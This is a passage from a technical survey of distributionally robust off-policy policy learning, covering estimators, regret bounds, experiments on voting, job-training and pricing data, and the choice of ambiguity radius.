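2. On other records, fit the propensities, $m_0(x,a;\alpha_0)$, and the matching function $m_1$ for the average of $Y(a)e^{-Y(a)/\alpha_0}$.
3. On the remaining records, estimate the average exponential by
$$\hat W_0(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat m_0(X_i,\pi(X_i);\alpha_0)+\hat w_i\big(e^{-Y_i/\alpha}-\hat m_0(X_i,A_i;\alpha_0)\big)\Big],$$
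where $n$ counts these records, and compute $\hat W_1(\alpha)$ in the same way from $m_1$.
4. Solve $-\log\hat W_0-\hat W_1/(\alpha\hat W_0)=\delta$ for $\alpha$, which places the worst case on the edge of the ball, and compute the robust value there.

Rotating the parts lets every record contribute to the final estimate. The predictions stay fixed at $\alpha_0$ while the exponentials of the observed rewards change with $\alpha$. This does little harm because the correction removes the model's error except where the propensities are also wrong. For action A in the gamble above, the best $\alpha$ is 1.11, and a model fitted exactly at $\alpha_0=1$ predicts 0.621 instead of 0.644. If the true propensities are 0.9 times the estimated ones, the average exponential has a bias of 0.0023, a tenth of that gap. Plain weighting without self-normalisation would have a bias of 0.064.

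Learning is harder than evaluation because the best $\alpha$ differs between policies, so one guess cannot be close to all of them. Kallus and colleagues still obtain regret of order $1/\sqrt n$ with flexibly estimated propensities, but they require a condition on regressions over a continuum of $\alpha$.

Pricing changes the method in substance, because a price can take any value in an interval. Almost no logged price exactly equals the one a new policy would charge, so weights based on exact matches would discard nearly the whole log. Xu and colleagues use a *kernel*, which gives a record more weight the closer its price is to the policy's, within a bandwidth $h$. A wider bandwidth uses more records but includes sales at the wrong prices. If the average outcome is smooth enough for the resulting bias to be of order $h^s$, balancing it against a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{nh}$ gives

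$$h\approx n^{-1/(2s+1)},\qquad \text{regret}\approx n^{-s/(2s+1)}\ \text{up to logarithms}.$$

Revenue from an individual customer drops to zero once the price exceeds what the customer will pay, so it is not a smooth function of price. Xu and colleagues assume that willingness to pay is a function of the context plus random noise with a smooth distribution, which makes average revenue smooth in price. The regret rate is $n^{-1/3}$ if the noise distribution function has one bounded derivative and $n^{-2/5}$ if it has two. Halving the regret then takes 8 or 5.7 times as many records, respectively. It takes 4 times as many for a finite set of actions, and 16 times as many under the $n^{-1/4}$ rate they report for an earlier method based on propensity weights alone.

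### Concept-only sets

The concept-only dual requires estimates of the functions $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$. Wang and colleagues divide the logged data into at least three folds and rotate the folds' roles.

1. On one fold, estimate the propensities and find the functions $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ that minimise the average dual loss. They build the functions from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials.
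2. On a second fold, regress the resulting dual loss on the context.
3. On a third fold, compute the doubly robust score with the dual loss in place of the reward.

Averaging the scores over all rotations and changing the sign gives the robust value. This is *cross-fitting*, which Kato and colleagues also use.

Estimates of $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ typically converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, but the estimate of the robust value can still converge at that rate. The true functions minimise the expected loss, so a small error in them raises the loss by only about the square of that error. An error of order $n^{-1/4}$ in the functions therefore causes an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the value. The doubly robust correction, which Wang and colleagues call debiasing, similarly reduces the effect of errors in the other two models, because only the product of their errors affects the value.

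Errors slightly below $n^{-1/4}$ are harder to achieve when there are more variables. Under the rate that Wang and colleagues cite, the functions must have more than $d/2$ derivatives when the context has $d$ continuous variables, so ten variables require more than five derivatives.

One fit per action is enough. Each record then has a score for every action, and a policy's estimated value is the average of the scores for the actions it selects. Learning becomes an ordinary policy search that doesn't alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier. For shallow trees, an exact search is feasible and avoids local optima.

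For a large enough log, Wang and colleagues bound the regret with probability at least $1-\beta$ by

$$\frac{C_0}{\sqrt n}\Big(65+8\kappa(\Pi)+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\Big),\qquad C_0=\frac{6}{\underline\pi}\Big(\bar\alpha\,e^{\bar\eta/\underline\alpha-1}+\bar\eta+\bar\alpha\delta\Big).$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ lies between $\underline\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$, and $\bar\eta$ is the largest magnitude of $\eta(x)$. The exponential makes $C_0$ very sensitive to contexts where $\alpha(x)$ is near zero. With $\bar\alpha=\bar\eta=1$, a radius of 0.2 and a minimum propensity of 1/9, $C_0$ is about 3,000 if $\underline\alpha$ is 0.2 and about 440,000 if it is 0.1. The required size of the logged dataset is also not given.

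Their lower bound uses the *Natarajan dimension*, the largest number of contexts for which one can name two actions each such that the class contains a policy for every combination of choices. For a radius of at most 0.2 and a sufficiently large log and dimension, every learning method has, for some distribution, an expected regret of at least

$$\frac1{120}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)}{n\,\underline\pi}}.$$

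Since $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Ndim}}$ up to a logarithmic factor, the upper and lower bounds match in $n$ and nearly match in complexity. The caption of the paper's comparison table omits this square root. The bounds depend differently on the lowest propensity, which enters the upper bound as $1/\underline\pi$ and the lower bound as $1/\sqrt{\underline\pi}$.

### Factored sets with finitely many contexts

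For the factored set, which gives contexts and rewards separate radii, Mu and colleagues avoid estimating functions by assuming a finite list of contexts with a known distribution. With $K$ cells, meaning pairs of context and action, the error and the regret are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n\,\log K}{n}},$$

with a constant that grows as the rarest cell becomes rarer. The bound also requires at least $2\log(2K/\varepsilon)/p^2$ records, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest cell and $1-\varepsilon$ the confidence level. With 1,000 equally common contexts, five actions and a lowest propensity of a ninth, that is about 2 billion records at the 95 per cent level.

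Another problem is that the estimator as written divides the sum in each cell by the expected number of records instead of the actual number, which can make the estimated robust value infinite. Suppose a cell is expected to have 100 records but has 80. At a radius of 0.2, the dual function then contains the term $\alpha\log(1/0.8)-\alpha\delta$, or about $0.023\,\alpha$, which rises without limit as $\alpha$ grows. This happens whenever such a cell has fewer than 82 records, or about 3 per cent of the time. Dividing by the actual count solves the problem and makes the propensities unnecessary. Wang and colleagues list the method as one that works with unknown propensities, which is true only after this change.

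For continuous contexts, Mu and colleagues expand the exponential as a Taylor series and fit a model to the average of each power of the reward. They give no guarantee for this version.

### Faster rates when few people are close to indifferent

For two treatments and a set in which only the contexts shift, Mandal states a regret bound of order

$$n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}},$$

where the errors of the outcome and propensity models shrink like $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$, and $d$ is now the number of parameters that describe a policy. The main contribution is a faster rate under a *margin condition*, adapted from work by Kitagawa and Tetenov on ordinary policy learning. With $\tau(x)$ again the average treatment effect in context $x$, it requires

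$$\Pr\big(|\tau(X)|\le t\big)\le\Big(\frac t{t_0}\Big)^a$$

for every $t$ up to some $t_0$. A larger margin parameter $a$ means fewer people for whom the two options are nearly equal. If effects are spread evenly between −10 and 10 percentage points, $a$ is 1. If every effect is at least 5 points in size, $a$ can be as large as one likes.

A short calculation shows where the rate comes from. Suppose the learned policy treats a share $D$ of people wrongly. Only a few of them can have effects near zero, so the regret is at least of order $D^{(1+a)/a}$. The sampling error in comparing this policy with the best one comes only from people on whom they disagree, so it is of order $\sqrt{D/n}$. A wrong policy can win the comparison only if the regret is no larger than the sampling error. Setting the two equal gives

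$$D\approx n^{-a/(2+a)},\qquad \text{regret}\approx n^{-(1+a)/(2+a)}.$$

The regret rate approaches the usual $n^{-1/2}$ as $a$ approaches zero, and $n^{-1}$ as $a$ grows. With 16 times as many records, regret falls by a factor of 4 at the usual rate, 6.3 when $a=1$, and nearly 16 when $a$ is very large.

This is consistent with the lower bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$. Those bounds concern the hardest distribution for each log size $n$, where some effects are too small to determine their sign from $n$ records. The margin condition limits how many people can have such small effects. The published lower bounds also concern the joint and concept-only sets, so they would not apply directly to this set.

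Mandal also has to change the algorithm, because maximising the dual on the same records used to score the policies creates a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, which would hide any faster rate. The new algorithm estimates the dual variables for each policy on one part of the log and compares the policies on another. The text and the formulas differ on which part is used for which step, but it only matters that the two parts are separate.

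The fast rate requires models accurate enough that $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$ does not dominate. At $a=1$, each model needs an error of about $n^{-1/3}$. A rate close to $1/n$ would require an error of nearly $n^{-1/2}$ for each, which flexible methods rarely achieve. Mandal proves the result for KL at any radius and for chi-squared only at small radii, and leaves the CVaR case open. The policy class must also contain the rule that treats exactly the people who benefit. As shown earlier, that rule is optimal under every shift in the contexts, so the theorem covers only cases in which the robust and ordinary objectives have the same best policy.

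Even there, the margin condition does not remove the difference described earlier between a worst case over individual scores and one over contexts. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 80 to about 90 per cent for everyone, and a random 10 per cent of people in the log were treated. Both models are exact, and the choice is to treat everyone or no one. Under the stated objective, treating everyone scores 0.1 and treating no one scores −0.1 at any radius. However, a treated person who failed has a doubly robust score of −8.9, because so few people in the log were treated. At a KL radius of 0.2 and with a very large log, the algorithm assigns a value of −0.95 to treating everyone and −0.53 to treating no one. It therefore chooses to treat no one, even though the treatment helps everyone, and more data of the same kind would not change the choice.

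The version for named groups does not have this problem. For $k$ groups, its sampling error is of order $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$, again with logarithmic factors and a dependence on the size of the policy class. Its model errors depend on the number of records in each group, so small groups can dominate the bound.

### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants. The lower bound for known propensities also holds when they are unknown, because the learner then has less information. A dash means the work gives no lower bound.

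| Set and source | Propensities | Contexts | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, Blanchet and colleagues | known | any | $\kappa/\sqrt n$ | $\kappa/\sqrt n$, for two actions and $\delta\le0.226$ |
| Joint, Kallus and colleagues | unknown | any | $1/\sqrt n$ | as in the row above |
| Joint with continuous prices, Xu and colleagues | unknown | any | $n^{-1/3}$ or $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithms | – |
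| Concept-only, Wang and colleagues | unknown | any | $\kappa/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Ndim}/n}$, for $\delta\le0.2$ |
| Factored, Mu and colleagues | known, as written | finite list, known distribution | $\sqrt{\log n\,\log K/n}$ | – |
| Covariate-only, Mandal | unknown | any | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, or about $n^{-(1+a)/(2+a)}$ with a margin; both need accurate models and fail if scores vary within a context | – |
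| Mix of $k$ named groups, Mandal | unknown | any, with recorded groups | $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$, up to logarithms and model errors | – |

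## Experiments, the choice of radius and the cost of caution

The regret bounds guarantee nothing unless a log has far more records than most do, so the practical case for robust learning depends on experiments. A robust policy may do better in a new environment because it guards against the shift, or because the robust objective is less sensitive to noise in a small log, which would help even without a shift. The experiments have to separate these two effects.

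### Simulations with normal rewards

Blanchet and colleagues simulate people with five characteristics, each between −1 and 1, and three actions with normally distributed rewards. The mean rewards are nonlinear functions of the characteristics, but the policies must be linear, so no policy in the class is ideal. They learn policies from logs of 500 to 2,500 records at a KL radius of 0.2, then estimate each policy's robust value at the same radius on 2,500 fresh cases. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions. POEM is the variance-penalising method of Swaminathan and Joachims.

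| Training records | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear policy | 0.0852 | 0.1031 | 0.1093 | 0.1120 | 0.1135 |
| POEM | 0.0621 | 0.0858 | 0.0972 | 0.1013 | 0.1057 |
| Robust linear policy | 0.0998 | 0.1120 | 0.1152 | 0.1166 | 0.1170 |
| Robust minus ordinary | 0.0146 | 0.0089 | 0.0059 | 0.0046 | 0.0035 |

The robust policy does better at every size, by 17 per cent with 500 records and 3 per cent with 2,500. The last row, which we computed, shows that from 1,000 records onwards the advantage is close to 9 divided by the number of records, so it is heading towards zero. If the two objectives had substantially different best policies, the advantage would level off at a positive number. Nearly all of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning faster, and any lasting benefit of aiming at the robust value is too small to see here.

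The robust policy may learn faster partly because it uses a different estimator. The ordinary policy maximises the plain inverse-propensity estimate, while the robust one uses self-normalised weights, which reduce propensity overfitting whatever the objective. An ordinary policy with self-normalised weights would have been a fairer baseline.

The design also shows why the robust policy favours actions with less variable rewards. The rewards of the three actions have standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. The second and third have mean rewards of the same shape, mirrored in one characteristic, so an ordinary policy has no reason to favour either overall. The robust rule subtracts $\sigma_a^2/(2\alpha^*)$ from each mean, where $\alpha^*$ is the rate at which the robust value falls as the radius grows. In the results, that rate is about 0.35 near a radius of 0.2, so the penalties are about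 0.91, 0.06 and 0.23. To be chosen over the second action, the third needs a mean 0.17 higher and the first needs one 0.86 higher, but the first action's mean never exceeds 0.2. The robust policy learned from 5,000 records also favours the second action.

Blanchet and colleagues also test a policy trained at a radius of 0.2 against different test radii. With 2,500 records, it outperforms the ordinary policy at test radii from 0.02 (0.2164 against 0.2141) to 0.4 (0.0646 against 0.0601). They conclude that the method is insensitive to the training radius, but the test supports a weaker claim because the training radius was 0.2 throughout.

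A second measure replaces the worst case with random shifts. It is the lowest average reward across 100 test sets, each shifted to a random distribution exactly 0.2 away in KL divergence. With 2,500 training records, it is 0.2460 for the robust policy and 0.2437 for the ordinary one. Both are about twice the worst-case values in the table at the same radius. A random shift mostly reweights people in ways unrelated to their rewards, so it lowers the average reward only slightly.

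### Voters in 101 Michigan cities

The voting data contain real differences between places. Blanchet and colleagues hold out each of the 101 cities in turn, learn a tree from the voters in the other 100, and score it on the held-out city with the inverse-propensity estimator. The trees have depth 3, which in the paper's convention means two levels of splits. The rewards are again net of costs, which range from 0.30 to 0.38.

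| Tree | Standard deviation over cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0686 | −0.0358 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0489 | −0.0223 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0518 | −0.0217 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0407 | −0.0190 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0429 | −0.0202 |

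The ordinary tree has a mean score of 0.0386. The robust trees have similar means, slightly higher at a radius of 0.1. The ordinary tree's lowest score is −0.2844. The robust trees' lowest scores are higher, and they rise as the radius grows. Blanchet and colleagues interpret this as the intended behaviour, with about the same average and better outcomes in the worst cities.

But the scores are noisy estimates, and the noise depends on the policy. A record has a weight of 9 if the policy chooses the letter the voter was sent, and 1.8 if the policy chooses no letter and the voter was sent none. Suppose turnout equals the cost for each action, which is roughly how Blanchet and colleagues set the costs. In a city of average size, with about 1,780 voters, the standard error is 0.034 for a policy that sends everyone the neighbours letter and 0.015 for one that sends nothing. With 200 voters, the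 figures are 0.103 and 0.043. A tree that sends fewer letters will therefore have a narrower spread of scores, and its low percentiles will be higher, even if every city responds identically.

The ordinary tree's lowest score, −0.2844, looks like an example of this noise. It would mean a turnout below 10 per cent, which is more likely to be sampling error in a small city than an actual result. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how much of the improvement in the lower percentiles is real. A comparison with a policy of sending no letters would have helped, because that policy has the smallest noise and is not designed to be robust.

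The robust trees do approach that policy. Blanchet and colleagues print an example at a radius of 0.4 that sends almost everyone nothing, with letters only for people born before about 1917 or living in unusually large households. They explain that sending nothing has the least variable reward, but the size of the ball gives a simpler reason. At this radius, the worst-case turnout is zero for any policy whose ordinary turnout is at most 33 per cent. Without a letter, turnout is about 30 per cent, so in the worst case nobody votes and the reward is −0.30. With the neighbours letter, turnout is 38 per cent, the worst-case turnout is 1.7 per cent and the reward is −0.36. Sending nothing has the higher worst-case reward because almost nobody votes under either action and it costs less.

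This caution loses little on average, mainly because the cost assigned to each action nearly cancels the average turnout under it. A campaign that sends no letters therefore loses almost nothing. If the letters had been nearly free, sending none would have lost several percentage points of turnout.

### Concept-only learning and the joint ball

Wang and colleagues compare their concept-only method with the joint-ball method on the simpler simulation by Blanchet and colleagues mentioned earlier, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The contexts lie in a five-dimensional unit ball, and the mean rewards are linear. Both methods estimate the unknown propensities with random forests. Both also use the same radius. The chain rule makes this a natural choice when the contexts do not shift.

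| Criterion, with 19,500 records | Radius | Concept-only method | Joint-ball method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-only robust value | 0.05 | 0.2310 | 0.0664 |
| Concept-only robust value | 0.1 | 0.1678 | 0.0616 |
| Concept-only robust value | 0.2 | 0.0831 | 0.0219 |
| Lowest reward on 100 perturbed test sets | 0.1 | 0.2167 | 0.2020 |

The concept-only method maximises the first criterion, so it was expected to win there. Its advantage at a radius of 0.1 drops from 0.106 to 0.015 on the perturbed test sets, where Wang and colleagues shift the reward distributions at random. They attribute the joint-ball method's poor results to its conservatism, since it protects against covariate shifts that never occur.

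That cannot explain a gap of 0.106. Suppose the contexts are spread evenly over the ball and the policy class is unrestricted. With the concept-only penalty of $\sigma_a\sqrt{2\delta}$ given earlier, the best possible value at a radius of 0.1 is about 0.20. The optimal policy for the joint ball comes within about 0.001 of this, because the two objectives penalise the three actions in similar proportions. Even the ordinary optimal policy, which ignores variance, reaches 0.18.

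A joint-ball policy with a value of 0.06 is therefore far from its own optimum, probably because of fitting problems such as errors in the estimated propensities or a search that stopped at a local optimum. Wang and colleagues did not compare against ordinary policy learning. Their method's value of 0.1678 is slightly below that of the ordinary optimum, perhaps because shallow trees cannot represent the slanted boundaries between actions. The simulation supports their estimator and search procedure but gives no evidence that concept-only robustness leads to better decisions than ordinary learning.

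Their second test uses a large randomised experiment on job counselling in France by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand. The policy assigns each unemployed person to intensive counselling from a public or a private agency, and the reward is 1 if the person finds work within six months. In 50 repetitions, the concept-only method again has the higher concept-only value.

Because the reward is 0 or 1, the French test is in effect a comparison with ordinary learning, provided that the best robust estimate is positive. But the concept-only method can also differ little in its choices, because with such rewards the objectives can disagree only where a small tree has to compromise between contexts. Better estimation is therefore again a likely source of the advantage. The concept-only theory also requires a minimum success rate of 9.5 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 18 per cent at 0.2, which some groups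 of long-term unemployed people may not reach.

### Changing the mix of people

Mu and colleagues test their factored method mainly on covariate shift. They fix the reward radius at 0.001 and vary the context radius, because they expect most of the change to be in the contexts. They compare the method with ordinary propensity-weighted learning, POEM and the joint KL ball, all of which learn linear rules that assign a probability to each action.

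The method's potential gain is clearest in the simulated test, which has four groups of people and four actions. In the training data, groups 1 and 3 make up 20 per cent of the population, and groups 2 and 4 make up the other 80 per cent.

| Average reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Groups 2 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

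The group number is one of the variables in the context, but a linear rule cannot separate odd numbers from even ones. In the simplified case where everyone must get the same action, action 3 is best in training, with an average reward of 0.44 compared with 0.35 for action 1. If the group shares are reversed in deployment, action 3 gives 0.26 and action 1 still gives 0.35. The two actions give the same reward when the shares are equal, which is a KL divergence of 0.22 from the training mix. A covariate-only method with a radius above 0.22 therefore prefers action 1. Compared with action 3, this choice loses 0.09 if the mix stays the same and gains 0.09 if it reverses.

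In the reported results, the factored policy does slightly worse than the ordinary one when the test population resembles the training population, and much better as the two populations differ more. Mu and colleagues kept the factored method's radius fixed but gave the joint ball and POEM their best setting for each test population, so the comparison favours those two methods. The joint-ball policy behaves like the ordinary one, as expected from the equivalence for 0/1 rewards.

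In the second test, the rule must label images of scenes, and the log records only whether the chosen label was right. The images fall into two groups, and the rule is not given an image's group. The first group makes up 70 per cent of the training data and 15 per cent of the test data, and the second makes up the rest. The third test trains the policy on voters from one Michigan city and deploys it in others, with a cost of 0.09 for any letter. The factored method does best in both tests, and its results improve as the radius for contexts increases.

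These tests show that the method works when the analyst knows what kind of shift to expect. Mu and colleagues created the shift in the images and chose the cities because their populations differ a lot. A campaign that picked two cities at random would probably see a smaller benefit. In another simulation, with normally distributed rewards, the joint ball also produces good policies, although the factored method loses less training performance for the same test performance. Both methods work when only the rewards shift. The joint ball's failure in the main tests therefore seems to come from the binary reward, and may not occur with rewards such as revenue or survival time.

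### Job training in shifted counties

Mandal builds artificial data modelled on GAIN, a Californian programme that assigned welfare recipients to job training. The log has 400 people from each of three counties, and the test population has 1,500 from each of three others. The policies are two-level decision trees. The KL and chi-squared balls have a radius of 0.4, and the CVaR version allows for a shift to any 30 per cent of the population. Results are averages over 12 random seeds.

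In the counties used to learn the policy, job training raises employment most among people with more education, but in the test counties it helps people with less education and harms those with more. Mandal reports that the CVaR policy does much better than the ordinarily learned policy in Alameda and Butte, two of the three test counties.

This reversal is the concept shift noted earlier, which lies outside Mandal's ambiguity set. We can use the published coefficients to see what would help. A good rule for the training counties treats everyone except people whose education is more than about a year below the average. In Alameda, that rule scores about −0.12 on Mandal's measure, which is the gain over doing the opposite for everyone, while treating everybody scores about 0.03. Any feature of an algorithm that makes it rely less on education will therefore improve the test result, whether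 or not that feature is related to the ambiguity set.

The objective gives little reason to ignore education. A small tree can nearly express the best training rule, and that rule stays best however the contexts shift, so the robust and ordinary optimal policies should be nearly the same. Mandal also finds that the CVaR and KL policies beat ordinary learning in the training counties, where nothing has shifted and ordinary learning directly optimizes the quantity being scored. This again suggests that the robust methods estimate more steadily from a log of 1,200 people. The gain might also come from the way the algorithm repeatedly refits trees against a running average of earlier ones. The experiment does not test the robust guarantee, but it suggests that a robust method may help where the guarantee does not apply.

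### Setting the radius from past differences

All of these methods leave the choice of radius to the user. Blanchet and colleagues describe this choice as more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure, and propose two ways of making it.

The first method uses differences between places in the existing data. They randomly put 20 per cent of the cities in the Michigan training set in one pool and the rest in another. They then estimate the KL divergence between the pools in two parts, one for the contexts and one for turnout given the context. For turnout, they compare logistic regressions fitted separately to each pool. Over 100 random splits, about 90 per cent of the estimated divergences were below 0.2, so they treat 0.2 as a reasonable radius.

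Pooling cities tends to make the estimate too small for a decision about a single new city. Suppose that half of the training population is young, and that the smaller pool contains two equally large cities, one with 80 per cent young voters and the other with 20 per cent. The pool is also half young, so its divergence from the training population is zero, although each city's divergence is 0.193. A pool's divergence is never larger than the average divergence of its members. An analyst who plans to deploy in one city should hold out one city at a time and correct for the extra sampling noise in small cities.

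The estimate also has two parts, and adding them discards information. Even if most of the measured divergence is in the contexts, a joint ball whose radius is the total includes distributions in which nearly all the divergence comes from a collapse in turnout. The two parts could instead serve as the radii of a factored set, which would exclude those distributions.

A radius measured in one application is a poor guide to the radius needed in another. Xu and colleagues apply a joint KL ball to pricing, and they have to assume that the radius is small enough to keep the robust revenue above zero. If 5 per cent of visitors buy at a given price, the radius must be below 0.051, about a quarter of the voting study's 0.2.

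### Setting the radius from a budget

The second proposal treats robustness as insurance. For each radius, the analyst computes the highest robust value that any policy in the class can reach. This value equals the ordinary optimum at a radius of zero and falls as the radius grows. Blanchet and colleagues call this fall the price of robustness. The decision maker names the largest fall they would accept and uses the largest radius that keeps the fall within that limit.

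The two proposals can give very different answers. Suppose the best policy has a turnout of 30 per cent and the campaign is willing to lose 5 percentage points. The radius is then the KL divergence between turnouts of 25 and 30 per cent, which is 0.006. The measured differences between cities suggested a radius of 0.2, at which the guaranteed turnout is only 5 per cent. The campaign would have to be willing to lose 25 points to cover those differences.

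Much of this disagreement arises because the budget limits the fall in the guaranteed value instead of the ordinary value that the robust policy loses if nothing changes. Blanchet and colleagues point out that this loss is smaller than the fall in the guarantee, because a robust policy does better in the old environment than in its worst case. With 0/1 rewards and no costs, the loss is usually zero however far the guarantee has fallen, since the robust policy is usually the same as the ordinary one. It would be more sensible to budget for this loss, which the analyst can estimate from the log for any radius.

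In the Michigan data, the ordinary value hardly changes as the training radius goes from 0 to 0.4. The robust value, measured at a fixed radius of 0.2, rises with the training radius up to about 0.2 and is flat after that. A limit on the loss of ordinary value would therefore allow any training radius up to 0.4, and the radius would have to be chosen on other grounds.

### Is the radius arbitrary?

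Critics can fairly say that the method only replaces one unknown, the distribution shift, with another, the right radius. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends substantially on the radius. Mandal leaves a data-driven way to set it to future work, and suggests it could be based on a small sample from the target population or on the differences between sites.

The objection is weaker if the analyst looks for the radius at which the decision changes instead of fixing one in advance. In the earlier choice between the neighbours letter and no letter, with turnouts of 40 and 30 per cent before costs, the letter has the higher robust value up to a radius of about 0.09, and sending nothing has the higher value beyond that. The campaign then has to judge only whether the new city might be further away than 0.09. If the same policy has the higher robust value at every plausible radius,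 the analyst does not need to choose an exact one.

Most decision makers can't interpret a KL divergence of 0.09, but they can understand that it allows a group's turnout to fall from 30 per cent to 12 per cent. People who know the region can say whether that has ever happened. If no one can say, and the decision changes across the range of shifts they consider possible, the log does not determine the right choice, and no method of setting the radius can resolve this.

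### Does the worst case ever happen?

The worst-case distribution is shifted by the full radius in whatever way most lowers the policy's reward, but real shifts are not chosen to harm the policy. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, the lowest reward in 100 random shifts was 0.246, compared with 0.117 in the worst case at the same distance from the training distribution. Mu and colleagues warn that if the shift is smaller than the user expected, a policy may be too conservative and perform worse than necessary.

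The usual defence is that the worst case is a bound rather than a forecast, and that a bound holds whatever causes the change. This is a good reply when certifying a policy. A hospital may need to know that a treatment rule stays above some minimum standard, which it cannot learn from a random shift. The defence is less convincing when choosing between policies, because the choice then depends on what happens in the worst case. In the Michigan example at a radius of 0.4, the campaign abandons letters because of an election in which almost nobody votes, which is not a valid reason if such an election cannot happen.

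Random shifts are also unrealistic. A recession or a new competitor changes many people's outcomes in the same direction, which a random reweighting of individuals almost never does. The harm from a real shift will usually lie between the random and the worst case, and neither kind of test can be used to estimate it.

Mu and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-case distribution before accepting the policy. This is easy for KL sets, because the weights are an explicit function of the rewards. If turnout collapses in every group at once in the worst case, the analyst can narrow the set, for example by fixing the outcomes within each group or by allowing only the mix of cities to change. This works better than reducing the radius, which makes the same implausible change milder but also reduces protection against the changes the analyst does expect.

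### Risk aversion under another name

For the joint KL ball, this last charge is almost literally true. At the optimal multiplier $\alpha^*$, the robust policy minimises the average of $e^{-Y/\alpha^*}$. It therefore maximises the expected value of the utility function

$$u(y) = 1 - e^{-y/\alpha^*},$$

which is a textbook model of a risk-averse person. In the first simulation, where $\alpha^*$ was about 0.35, the robust policy is the choice of someone who would exchange a coin toss for a reward of 1 or nothing for a certain reward of 0.22.

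One difference is that a person's utility function is a matter of taste, whereas the radius of the ball and the spread of rewards determine $\alpha^*$, and the ball comes with a guarantee about new populations. But this does not explain why a large organisation should care about the spread of individual outcomes. In the earlier gamble, action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and action B pays 0.55 for certain. If the environment stays the same, a firm with 10,000 customers that always takes A will earn an average within about 0.01 of 0.60, because the luck of individual customers averages out. The firm's only good reason to prefer B is a fear that the 0.60 itself will change.

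The joint ball uses variation between individuals as a stand-in for change between environments, and it may be a poor one. Reweighting can lower the average reward a lot when logged rewards vary widely, but not at all when they are constant. If every logged customer renewed a subscription, the ball treats renewal as certain in any new market, because it excludes outcomes that never occurred in the old one. It also allows a large fall in average sales for a product whose individual sales are erratic, even though that average may be the same everywhere.

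The objection is weaker against sets that vary only the contexts or the proportions of named groups. If the reward in every context is a fair coin toss, the covariate-only value stays at 0.5 at any radius, while the risk-averse person above would still accept much less than 0.5 to avoid the toss. These sets penalise differences between the average rewards of groups. An organisation that might meet a different mix of groups has reason to care about those differences, however many people it serves.

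When records come from many sites, an analyst can also test directly whether the variance of individual outcomes is a good stand-in for variation between sites. In the Michigan data, the analyst would measure how much average turnout under each letter varies between cities, after removing sampling noise, and compare that with the variance of individual votes. If the letters with the most variable individual votes are not the ones whose averages vary most between cities, the joint ball is penalising the wrong actions.
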